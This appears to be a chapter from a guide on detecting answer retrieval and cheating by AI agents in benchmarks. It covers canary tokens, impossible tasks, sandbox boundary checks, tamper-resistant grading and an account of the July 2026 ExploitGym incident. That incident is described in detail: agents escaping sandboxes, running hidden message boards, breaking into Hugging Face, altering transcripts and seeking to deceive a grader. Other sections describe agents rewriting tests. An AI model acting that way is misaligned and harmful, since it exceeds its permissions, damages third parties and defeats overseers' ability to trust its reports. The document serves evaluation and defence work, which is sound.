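An evaluator can use the same principle against retrieval by drawing each false entry at random from the wrong options. They can also publish a hash of the list before the run. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Others can later use the hash to confirm that the evaluator didn't choose the false entries to fit the results. *MedPhysBench* publishes a hash for its secret test items.

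If the canary is a long random token, a single match is enough to show that the token reached the agent somehow. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible tokens of 128 random bits, so even a trillion guesses would have only about 3 chances in 10^27 of hitting the right one. But such a token can serve as a planted answer only if the task's answer is a long string, such as a flag. For other tasks, the token has to go in the text around the answer, and an agent can copy the answer without copying the token.

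### Matching an altered copy

An agent may drop or change a character when it copies a token, so the evaluator has to decide how close a match must be. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) give a complete rule for *AgentFairBench*, their benchmark that tests whether AI agents discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage. Their 28-character token is the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and six hexadecimal digits, joined by hyphens. They attach it to every item in the private test set and search for it in the records that people submit with their scores.

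The search first looks for the exact token, ignoring letter case and extra spaces. It then slides a 28-character window along the text and counts the fewest single-character changes that would turn the window into the token. It divides this number by 28 and subtracts the result from one to get a similarity score. A score of 0.85 or more counts as a match, which allows up to four changes.

To estimate false alarms, Morla and colleagues ran the search on 528 pieces of model-written text, about 68,000 characters, generated from prompts that did not contain the token. It flagged none of them, and the highest similarity was 0.308. With no false alarms in 528 texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. They also calculate a probability of about 2 in 10^34 that the token would appear at a given position in random text.

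That calculation treats all 28 characters as random, but 22 of them are predictable. A model that knows the benchmark's name and the usual form of such tokens could write those 22 correctly and guess the other six hexadecimal digits. It would produce the exact token once in 16.8 million tries, but the second stage tolerates four wrong characters, so two correct digits are enough. A random guess gets at least two right about one time in twenty. The 528 control texts don't cover this case, since none of them came close to the token's format. If the token were 32 random hexadecimal digits, an evaluator could tolerate four wrong digits and the probability of a false match would be about 5 in 10^30 per guess.

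### Training or retrieval

A match shows that the value reached the model, but not when. Morla and colleagues note that their token could have come from the training data or from the model's context, for example if someone had pasted the benchmark's repository into the prompt. A model that memorised the key in training has an inflated score, but it hasn't crossed any boundary during the run.

The evaluator can rule out training by generating the canary after the developer has finished training the model, provided that the model hasn't been updated since. *MedPhysBench* can renew its test in this way because it generates its 1,200 test items from a secret key. If the items leak, a new key produces a new set.

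Planting a different canary in each copy of the answer key can also show which copy the agent read. For example, an evaluator might keep one copy on the grading server and another in a backup. If the agent submits the flag planted in the backup, the evaluator knows to look for how the agent reached it.

Changing the canaries for every run helps evaluators recognize information carried over from earlier runs. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested honeypots against ARTEX, an automated attack system whose database persisted between tasks. In 147 of 176 runs, its tools returned records from other tasks, and in 22 of those the records came from an earlier run against the same software flaw. If every run had the same canary, an agent could submit a value that an earlier run had found. Roh and colleagues filled in their fake secrets anew for each run. When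 canaries are unique to each run, a match to an earlier run's canary would point to a shared memory or cache rather than a new breach.

Evaluators can plant new canaries only in copies of the answer key that they control. Any canaries in the public copies on dataset sites and forums were planted before the benchmark's release, so later models may have trained on them. To distinguish training from retrieval, the evaluator can rerun the model with its tools off and no access to the key. If the model still gives the planted wrong answers, it probably learned them in training; otherwise, it more likely retrieved them in the original run.

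### Impossible tasks and randomised answers

If no honest solution can pass a task, a pass is a warning sign. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests of existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected result, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a second one that demanded a different result. They told agents to follow the instructions over the tests, so any agent that passed had violated the instructions.

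Tasks based on SWE-bench were kept only if both the original correct patch and an empty patch failed the altered tests. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. GPT-5 passed 76% of the remaining one-off tasks and 54% of the remaining conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off versions of LiveCodeBench's self-contained problems.

Most of these passes came from gaming the grader, because the agents could read and edit the tests. Some agents rewrote the tests, and others wrote code that treated the test cases differently from other inputs. An evaluator who uses an impossible task to detect retrieval has to put the tests out of the agent's reach, so that a pass suggests the agent got access to them anyway. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate fell nearly to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from code written broadly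 enough to satisfy unexpected tests. An evaluator would therefore still need to measure how often honest agents pass, and to require more than one pass before flagging a run.

Impossible tasks may also make agents more likely to cheat, a concern that applies to the ExploitGym runs too. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after a failure, the average pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%, perhaps because some agents took shortcuts after honest attempts failed. Letting agents stop and report a faulty task cut GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The cheating rate on impossible tasks is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary tasks.

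In *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?*, Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2025) rewrite each question so that it has several correct answers, then publish one of them, chosen at random, as the official answer. For instance, a question whose answer is 18 could ask the solver to add either 1 or 2, whichever it chooses. Even a perfect solver can't know whether the official answer is 19 or 20, so its expected score on such questions is at most 50%. A score well above that suggests that the system has seen the key. They designed the method to detect training on the test, but copying answers during a run would raise the score in the same way.

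With 200 such questions, an honest model that solves every question would expect 100 matches and would reach 120 only about 0.3% of the time. If it copied 40% of the official answers, it would expect 140 matches and would almost certainly reach 120. A weaker model that can solve only 60% of the questions and copies just as much would expect 116 matches and would reach 120 only about 31% of the time. The test is therefore less sensitive to copying by weaker models, even though they have more to gain from it. The test also halves every honest score, which makes it harder to tell models apart.

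### What canaries miss

An agent that looks up only a few answers may never come across a planted one. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 500 entries are false and the agent looks up ten questions it can't solve. It has a 66% chance of seeing none of the false entries, and less than a 1% chance of seeing three. Planted answers are therefore much better at detecting wholesale copying than at detecting occasional lookups.

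An agent can also read a false entry and reject it. One of the search agents that Han and colleagues tested compared its own answer with a leaked one, then submitted the leaked one. A more careful agent could make the same comparison and keep its own answer if the key looked wrong.

Roh and colleagues ran honeypot experiments that give some idea of how often an attacker finds a planted value without using it. They tested ARTEX against web applications containing fake secrets, and in 55 of the 110 valid runs, the secret they extracted from its work was a fake. ARTEX reported the fake as genuine in 30 of those 55 runs and questioned it in seven. In the other 18, the fake appeared only in its raw tool output. An evaluator who counted only secrets reported as genuine would have caught 30 of the 55. Searching the tool output as well would have caught them all, but that output is part of the transcript,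 which an agent may be able to alter.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs against the same kind of defence. It was instructed to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and to note any decoys, so its submissions don't show how often it came across one. ARTEX was also instructed to be sceptical, and its doubts usually came from consistency checks, such as noticing that a page returned the same secret whatever it sent. Suspecting one value didn't always lead it to suspect others. In one run it decided an administrator's password was a decoy because the login failed, then reported a planted key from the same file as real.

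Instructions can greatly improve an agent's ability to recognise traps. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test of Rouxii, an AI agent for security testing, which identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt included clues for detecting them and 19% when it didn't. Those honeypots were whole fake systems, which give an agent more to examine than a single false answer does. Still, a value containing the word "canary" is easy to recognise. Marker strings have to be recognisable so that developers can filter them out, but a canary meant to catch retrieval should look like an ordinary entry. However, the more ordinary a planted answer looks, the more often an honest solver will produce it by chance.

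Canaries in the key also can't detect an agent that gets the answers without opening the key. In the ExploitGym runs, agents worked out flags from the benchmark's published code. An agent may also find the answer in a paraphrase or an online write-up that never contained the canary.

False entries in the key can also lower honest scores. If 20 of 500 answers are wrong, a perfect model can score at most 96%. The evaluator can leave those questions out of the score, which makes the test slightly smaller, or grade them against true answers stored elsewhere, which then need protection too. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding extra questions to a benchmark instead of changing real ones. The creators of a public benchmark also have to consider people who download the key without knowing that some of it is false.

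A fake flag that an agent can find through legitimate work also lowers honest agents' scores and makes them look like cheats. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) added fake flags, misleading hints and decoy pages to web security challenges without changing the real solutions. Models that still found the real flag typically needed about 20 more turns, and others followed the decoys or submitted wrong flags.

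The same can happen with alerting tokens. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct access key in its instructions but used a planted one it found on the debugging page, and the service cut the agent off. Before throwing out a score, an evaluator should check whether the agent could have come across the canary while doing the task as intended.

If no canary appears in a submission, the evaluator should check that the answer key contained one. Golinelli and colleagues use a browser to confirm that their decoys are present in the pages that agents receive. An answer key needs a similar check, because an agent that copies from a key without a canary will submit answers with no canary in them, just as an honest agent would.

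## Checking after the run that the boundary held

A traffic log with no suspicious connections and a submission without canaries are weak evidence that the model didn't retrieve answers if the sandbox's controls weren't working. Boundary verification tests those controls. Before the run, the evaluator lists the conditions the sandbox has to meet, such as "no route to the internet except the package mirror" (an internal copy of a public package registry). After the run, the evaluator tests each condition and records the result.

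For an agent that has to repair a bug in an open-source library, part of the list might look like this:

| Condition written before the run | Test after the run |
|---|---|
| The sandbox can reach only the package mirror and the model service | Compare the network rules with a saved copy; try other destinations from an identical sandbox |
| The mirror offers no release of the library newer than the bug | Request a newer release from the mirror |
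| The project's history ends at the date of the bug | Search the sandbox's original files for later changes |
| The sandbox has no access to any folder containing the answer key | Compare the list of shared folders with a saved copy |
| The agent's login can read from the mirror but not write to it | Try to write with the same login; look for new files and accounts on the mirror |

### Why the list comes first

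Writing the conditions before seeing the results prevents the evaluator from choosing them to fit the run, and it settles what counts as a breach. In the Kimi K3 case, the network rules allowed the agent to connect to the benchmark's repository, but the run would still have failed a written condition that the agent can't reach it. Conditions should therefore describe what the agent can reach instead of repeating the network rules.

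*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers, several of which can be turned directly into conditions to check after a run. For example, the sandbox should be able to reach only the outside hosts that the task needs, and the agent should not be able to write to the host machine's folders outside a dedicated working directory. Many benchmarks would fail some of the questions. The team also built an automated auditor from the same research, and it reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a task.

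The evaluator should also do the tests before the run starts, when a failure would only delay it. Such a test could have exposed the open connection in Irregular's exercises. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### Comparing the settings with a snapshot

The simplest check compares the sandbox's settings after the run with a snapshot that the evaluator saved beforehand in a place the agent can't reach. The snapshot covers the network rules, the image (the template of files and software the sandbox starts from), the mounts (folders shared from other machines) and the credentials. It should also include each credential's permissions on the server that accepts it, because someone could widen those without changing anything in the sandbox.

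Many harnesses open the network to download software, then tighten the rules before the agent starts. The evaluator should take the snapshot after that change, or the comparison will flag it in every run.

If the settings match, they may still have been wrong both times. In Anthropic's incidents, the misconfiguration was part of the set-up, so a comparison would probably have found no difference. If the settings differ, the evaluator has to find out whether the agent, the harness or a member of staff changed them.

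A comparison also can't detect an answer that was in the image from the start, so the evaluator has to search the image for material from the answer key. These searches can produce many false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models build and improve AI agents, describes a script that its developers use before any scored run. The script scans a trial run's files, model calls and event log for strings that suggest a leak, and it is deliberately oversensitive. It produced 348 hits across seven tasks, and human readers found no real leak among them. One flagged phrase was "ground truth", which the agents had used for test cases they made up themselves.

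### Probing from an identical sandbox

Probing tests what the settings do in practice. The evaluator starts a new sandbox with the same image, network rules and credentials, and runs a script that tries to reach both forbidden and permitted destinations. The new sandbox should be in the same part of the network as the original, because many rules apply to a range of addresses. One of the forbidden destinations should be an internet server run by the evaluator, so that a successful probe doesn't disturb anyone else and leaves a record the evaluator can read.

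A request to a permitted destination should succeed, so it serves as a positive control. If the package mirror doesn't respond either, the sandbox may have had no working network, and the failed requests to forbidden destinations are not evidence that the rules work. The evaluator can also deliberately open a route to a forbidden destination in a separate test and confirm that the script detects it. Every probe that passes a sensor should appear in the traffic logs, so the probes also test the sensors.

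The script has to try every path on the list the evaluator uses to interpret a quiet log. It should also ask permitted services for forbidden content, such as a newer release of the library from the mirror or a web page from the model service. A script that only tried to open outside websites directly would have missed the route Prime Intellect found through its model service.

If the forbidden requests fail and the control succeeds, those routes were closed to the copy at the time of the probe. The agent may still have found a route the script didn't try, especially one that depended on an unknown software flaw, as in the ExploitGym runs. If a forbidden request succeeds, the route was probably open to the agent too, and the evaluator needs the logs to find out whether the agent used it.

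Probes are particularly good at exposing controls that failed silently. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report such a failure at the company General Reasoning, where they trained groups of agents to work together. In one task, the agents had to write a database server from scratch in Rust. A second sandbox was supposed to confine the finished program while the grader tested it, but it had never started, so the grader had been running programs without it. The team discovered the problem when they found that a "Rust" server launched a Python one. A probe that attempted something the second sandbox should have blocked would have exposed the failure before training.

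### Matching the transcript against outside logs

The evaluator can find gaps in the transcript and the traffic logs by comparing the two. Each tool call expected to cause traffic should have a log entry, and each log entry should match a tool call or another known source.

In the hypothetical run from the discussion of traffic logs, the proxy logged a package download at 10:05:02 and a download of the solution archive at 10:10:05. If the transcript contains a package installation at 10:05 and no other command until 10:12, the first download has a matching tool call and the second doesn't. The agent may have started a script earlier that kept running in the background, the harness may have failed to capture a command, or someone may have altered the transcript. The evaluator can't tell from the mismatch which of these happened, but now knows which few minutes to investigate.

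If a download appears in the transcript but not in the logs, a sensor may have failed, the traffic may have taken an unmonitored path, or a local cache may have supplied the file.

The evaluator can rarely match each logged request to a command the agent ran, because one installation command can send hundreds of requests and the agent's software also sends its own. The evaluator can instead group the requests by time and destination, then set aside those that match background traffic recorded during a trivial task.

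The two records can agree even if both missed some activity. Their agreement is also weak evidence if the agent could alter both. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs.

Some designs therefore keep a separate record of the agent's activity where the agent can't alter it. Zarov and colleagues log every tool call outside the sandbox. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a framework for grading coding agents that uses a relay outside the sandbox to record every request to the model. SplitBench treats the relay's record as trusted and the harness's transcript as untrusted. If an evaluator compared the two, a request found only in the relay's record would show that the transcript is incomplete.

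### Traces in shared services and at the benchmark's host

Anything an agent leaves in other systems remains after its sandbox is deleted. After the run, the evaluator should list the accounts, access tokens, files and plugins that have appeared in shared services since the snapshot, and trace each one to a person or to the harness. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff found unauthorised accounts and plugins in the company's package repository.

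An unexplained account or file shows that some run wrote to the service. Identifying the run is difficult if every sandbox uses the same login, as many of OpenAI's did. Even if the evaluator finds nothing, the agent may have read from the service or deleted what it wrote.

The evaluator can also ask the benchmark's host, such as Hugging Face or GitHub, for a log of who downloaded the answers during the run, and check it for requests from the evaluator's own public IP addresses. This log is valuable because an agent that has taken over the evaluator's network can't alter it unless it also breaks into the host.

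The timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the July incident includes an example of activity that a dataset host could see. On 26 May 2026, agents in an unrelated research workload checked whether they could open two Hugging Face benchmark datasets that required approval, then requested access to both. Hugging Face would have received those requests even if OpenAI had kept no log.

A match in the host's log shows that the answers were downloaded to the evaluator's network, but a colleague or the benchmark's setup software could have downloaded them. Finding no match is weaker evidence. Agents at OpenAI were using other people's access tokens that day and had set up a relay on Hugging Face's own servers, so a search for OpenAI's accounts and addresses might have missed some of their requests. The host may also refuse to share its logs or have already deleted them, and its logs don't cover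 downloads from copies on other sites.

### Rerunning with the route closed

If the other checks suggest that a route to the answers was open, the evaluator can close it, rerun the benchmark and compare the scores. Han and colleagues did this by blocking Hugging Face. The most detailed example is Gupta and colleagues' test of the leaked project history in SWE-Bench-Pro.

The two conditions differed only in the later history, so the agents lost nothing they needed for honest work. With internet access off, they also couldn't get the missing fixes from the web. Gupta and colleagues also counted confirmed leaks, solved tasks in which the agent had displayed the exact change containing the reference fix.

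| Model | Score with leaked history | Score without it | Drop in points | Tasks with a confirmed leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 | 4.67% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 | 5.33% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50.15% | 50.10% | 0.05 | 0.90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 | 0.21% |

The largest drop was in an open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder Next, which fell from 57.75% to 43.39%.

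The score drop and the number of confirmed leaks measure different things. Opus 4.6 lost more points than its confirmed leaks can explain, probably because the count misses other ways to learn the fix from the history, such as reading a later change that contains the same edit. GPT-5.4 had more confirmed leaks than lost points, which suggests that it could have solved some of those tasks without seeing the fix. Retrieval can also occur when the score barely changes, as with Sonnet 4.5, which displayed the reference fix in a few of the tasks it solved.

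A small change in score may be chance. Gupta and colleagues ran each model five times on all 731 tasks, which gives each score a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, a difference of less than about 2.3 points could be chance. With a single run in each condition, that threshold would rise to about five points, and the drops for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would have been too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing the results task by task would make the test more sensitive.

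The comparison can also mislead if the agent retrieves the answer another way. Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from OpenSWE, another set of software tasks, but left the network open. In one audit, agents had fetched the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. An evaluator who reran the tasks with only the history removed would have underestimated how much retrieval had raised the scores.

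Closing several routes at once avoids this problem but, as in Cursor's rerun, doesn't show how much each one contributed. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of AI agents for web research, reports that the accuracy of several models dropped noticeably after its developers both filtered web pages and restricted file access.

### Boundaries that open and close

A check made after the run shows only the state of the boundary at the time of the check. Suppose a run lasts from 10:00 to 11:00, and an engineer opens the network at 10:20 for maintenance and closes it at 10:35. Snapshots from before and after the run will match, and a probe at 11:05 will show that the route is closed.

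The evaluator can log every change to the network rules, permissions and mounts, store the log where the agent can't edit it, and search it afterward for changes made during the run. The log won't include a route that the agent opened through a software flaw, because nobody changed a rule.

Repeated probes from a neighbouring sandbox can catch some of those openings. If an opening lasts 15 minutes and occurs at a random time, an hourly probe has a one in four chance of falling within it, while probing every ten minutes ensures that at least one probe does. However, a flaw that the agent exploits from its own sandbox may not give a neighbouring sandbox any access.

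A connection opened under the loose rules used during set-up can survive after the rules tighten for the agent's run. In Zarov and colleagues' system, the agent's first command has to wait until the new rules are in force and the proxy has closed every connection made under the old ones.

OpenAI plans to test its boundaries regularly. In its August 2026 technical report, the company wrote that it is adding "automated probers" to check whether its controls are working as intended, and "deception-based tripwires", which are presumably decoys similar to alerting tokens. Simple probes can't find a route that takes skill to open, and OpenAI is separately developing tools that use its models to look for weaknesses in its research environments. It describes all of this as work in progress and does not appear to have published any results from the probers or tripwires.

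### Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach

A check that runs inside the sandbox relies on tools that the agent could have changed. For example, an agent with administrator rights might alter the program that lists files to leave out the agent's own changes.

Zarov and colleagues designed their training environments assuming that agents will use any ability they have. Their agents have administrator rights and can rewrite almost any file in the sandbox, so the team trusts only components outside it: the layer that isolates the sandbox from the machine underneath, the server that runs the task, and services such as the network proxy. The reference answers stay on the server, which sends hidden tests into the sandbox only when it grades a submission.

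To detect tampering, the server requests a list of the sandbox's programming tools and grading files before grading, with the time each last changed, and compares it with a list made during set-up. It repeats the comparison after grading, before awarding any credit. The agent can reset a file's modification time, but it lacks the permission needed to fake the separate change time.

The list comes from tools inside the sandbox, so an agent that replaced several of them together could hide what it had done. Zarov and colleagues considered hashing those tools but rejected the idea as circular, because the untrusted sandbox would compute the hashes. Uploading a clean checking program wouldn't help either, since the agent controls the software that would run it. They haven't seen an agent replace the tools this way, and they expect that searching the log of tool calls kept outside the sandbox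 would reveal it.

SplitBench avoids relying on the agent's sandbox by grading the work elsewhere. After the agent finishes, a separate environment with no network access copies the files the agent changed, without running them. SplitBench adds those files to a fresh copy of the original image and runs the tests there. A trusted program called the Oracle, which holds the expected answers, sends in only the test inputs and checks the outputs.

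In one task, the agent has to extend a small scripting language so that a new expression picks out every second letter of "abcdef". The test environment receives the expression and returns the modified language's output. The Oracle then compares that output with "ace", which was never in the test environment. Even if the agent's code takes over that environment, the code can't read the answer there or mark the task as passed.

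Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks to this design. SplitBench's verdict matched the original grader's in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. The team then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the grading code, but not the hidden answers, and asked it to pass without solving the tasks. SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 attempts that the model completed. Most of the 42 successful attempts exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench. In one case, the model read the expected answer in a comment that an AI agent had left in the grading code while converting the task.

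These results are evidence about the grading but not about the boundary, because the instructions told Opus 5.5 not to escape its container or attack the relay, the proxy or the underlying machine. Houlamy and colleagues also exclude escapes through bugs in the isolation software, and they don't try to prevent an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to reach. An evaluator who adopts SplitBench therefore still needs traffic logs and probes to look for retrieval by either route.

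## The ExploitGym runs of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on the cyber-attack benchmark ExploitGym when they escaped from their sandboxes through a flaw in a service they were allowed to use, then broke into Hugging Face. Both companies have published accounts of the incident, and outside researchers have studied the agents' transcripts, so readers can compare what each record showed and when.

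### The benchmark and the sandbox

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each built from a real flaw in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The agent must turn a known flaw into a working attack on a target machine, then submit a flag from that machine as proof. Its instructions are to use only the specified flaw. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the best results from the paper that introduced the benchmark in May: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120.

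The July incident involved two newer OpenAI models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model never intended for release. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on it. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and reduced the models' tendency to refuse.

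The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. Their only intended outlet was a shared package cache, which could reach the internet to fetch software.

### What OpenAI noticed

OpenAI's August report describes four occasions on which its staff or monitoring tools noticed something wrong.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
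| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, which is a scan for services that accept connections | Traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package cache | Found that agents had taken over the cache, rebuilt it, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |

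The report lists no alert at OpenAI between 5 and 19 July. The agents had internet access from 8 July and were inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

On 27 June, responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were leaving each other messages in the package cache and using the cache to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but a plausible inference is that scanning a network looks normal in a test of hacking. The agents had gained administrator rights over the cache on 26 June, and OpenAI didn't discover this until 5 July.

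The cache failed late on 4 July because the agents had overloaded it. Responders then found an account the agents had created and plugins that let them run commands on the server. They took the cache offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a fresh copy. They also blocked the flaw the agents had used and removed the login that new sandboxes would otherwise have shared. But the sandboxes could still reach a shared server with internet access, so another flaw in the cache software could let the agents out again.

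OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, or understand the significance of agents communicating, although responders had identified the board on 27 June. The company now concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It adds that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. These explanations come from OpenAI's own account, because the independent investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the company's safeguards.

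### From the package cache to Hugging Face

An agent reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt cache at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Later that day, agents set up a new message board by writing messages as folder names in the cache, where other agents could read them.

The fullest description of the board comes from an investigation by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Some agents took charge of projects and assigned work to others. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

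On 9 July, agents took control of a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using for CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. This gave them a base outside OpenAI's network. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face server to return its own credentials, and that afternoon another agent ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of its servers.

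According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort real threats from routine noise in its security data. The system flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. The disclosure states that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack.

While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered logs from the hijacked sandbox. It later combined them with its own platform logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Neither set of logs came from OpenAI, so the evidence didn't depend on OpenAI's monitoring.

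On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later came from a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. At first, nobody connected it with Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the link on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face had replaced two of them during its own response. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the hostname of OpenAI's package cache and the same outside account.

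### The flags and the impossible tasks

The agents could learn the flags without Hugging Face. ExploitGym computes each flag from details of the task and a seed value, and the default seed is public. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent suggested that OpenAI's runs used the default. Another later extracted the real flag from its target machine and confirmed that it matched the computed one. After that, the agents could compute the flag for any of their tasks.

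This already counts as retrieval during the run. But the agents were reluctant to submit the computed flags. Greenblatt and the METR researchers found that the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second AI model to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag without using the specified flaw. Agents that had seen a computed flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the checker to find where the flag first appeared.

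OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the computed flags. Instead, they spent the following days looking for ways to deceive one.

Many of them were working on tasks that may have no honest solution. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been answered correctly by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

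OpenAI concludes that the difficulty of the tasks was a significant reason agents probed their sandboxes and found the board. The length of the runs also mattered, since agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part, and an agent on an unsolvable task has no reason to finish early. The finding fits the concern in *ImpossibleBench* that impossible tasks encourage cheating, although the tasks here came with ExploitGym and OpenAI had not planned them as a test of honesty.

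The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. Greenblatt and the METR researchers cite an estimate by the benchmark's developers that 30–40% of the targets can't be attacked through the specified flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that no model has solved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have obtained some correct flags by other means. OpenAI would not have caught the latter in scoring, because it didn't check which flaw an agent had used.

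### What the agents took, and why

Accounts of the break-in disagree about what the agents were trying to obtain. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models had found a way "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database", and described them as intent on finding a solution for ExploitGym.

Six days later Hugging Face, the company that had been attacked, published its own account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test solutions. According to the summary, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges and solutions.

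*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes a more definite and apparently earlier version of the summary, in which the agents accessed "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions stored in five datasets". If that wording did come first, Hugging Face later became less certain that the datasets contained solutions.

OpenAI's August report gives more detail about the files. On 12 July, agents downloaded a private 16 MB CyberGym archive and a private 731 MB CyberGym file. Other agents read rows from private datasets, including ten from a dataset for evaluating models. The report doesn't match these files to Hugging Face's five datasets or establish that they held solutions to ExploitGym tasks. The July statement said that the models found a way to obtain solutions, but the August report says they "attempted" to steal one.

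The timing limits how many scores the largest file could have affected. The file reached OpenAI's own environment at 17:28 UTC on 12 July. A large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running about 16 hours earlier, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Those agents could not have used the file in their submissions.

Greenblatt and the METR researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. It found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were seeking task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30%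 as trying to find solutions or other agents' records.

These motives are hard to separate. An agent might want the record of an earlier attempt to copy its solution or to see what the scorer had accepted. The search for Hugging Face logins began when an agent found a restricted dataset of CyberGym attempts by another company's model, which could have served either purpose. Some agents also hoped that Hugging Face hosted their target machines, because they could then replace an unbreakable target with an easier one. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September investigation based on public evidence, adds that agents searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their evaluation.

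The investigators' conclusion also fits what the agents already had. The agents could compute the flags, so a stolen list of flags would have been little use to them. Many were confident that their task was impossible, and if it was, there was no genuine solution to steal. They thought they still needed a way to make a flag look as though they had earned it.

The percentages are less reliable than the general conclusion, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts. They noticed it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

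Their evidence was extensive but had gaps. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI first selected roughly 285 transcripts for them, but these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After they asked for more, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They found it for 93 of them, and they estimate that the transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators could not question the internal model, and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside their scope.

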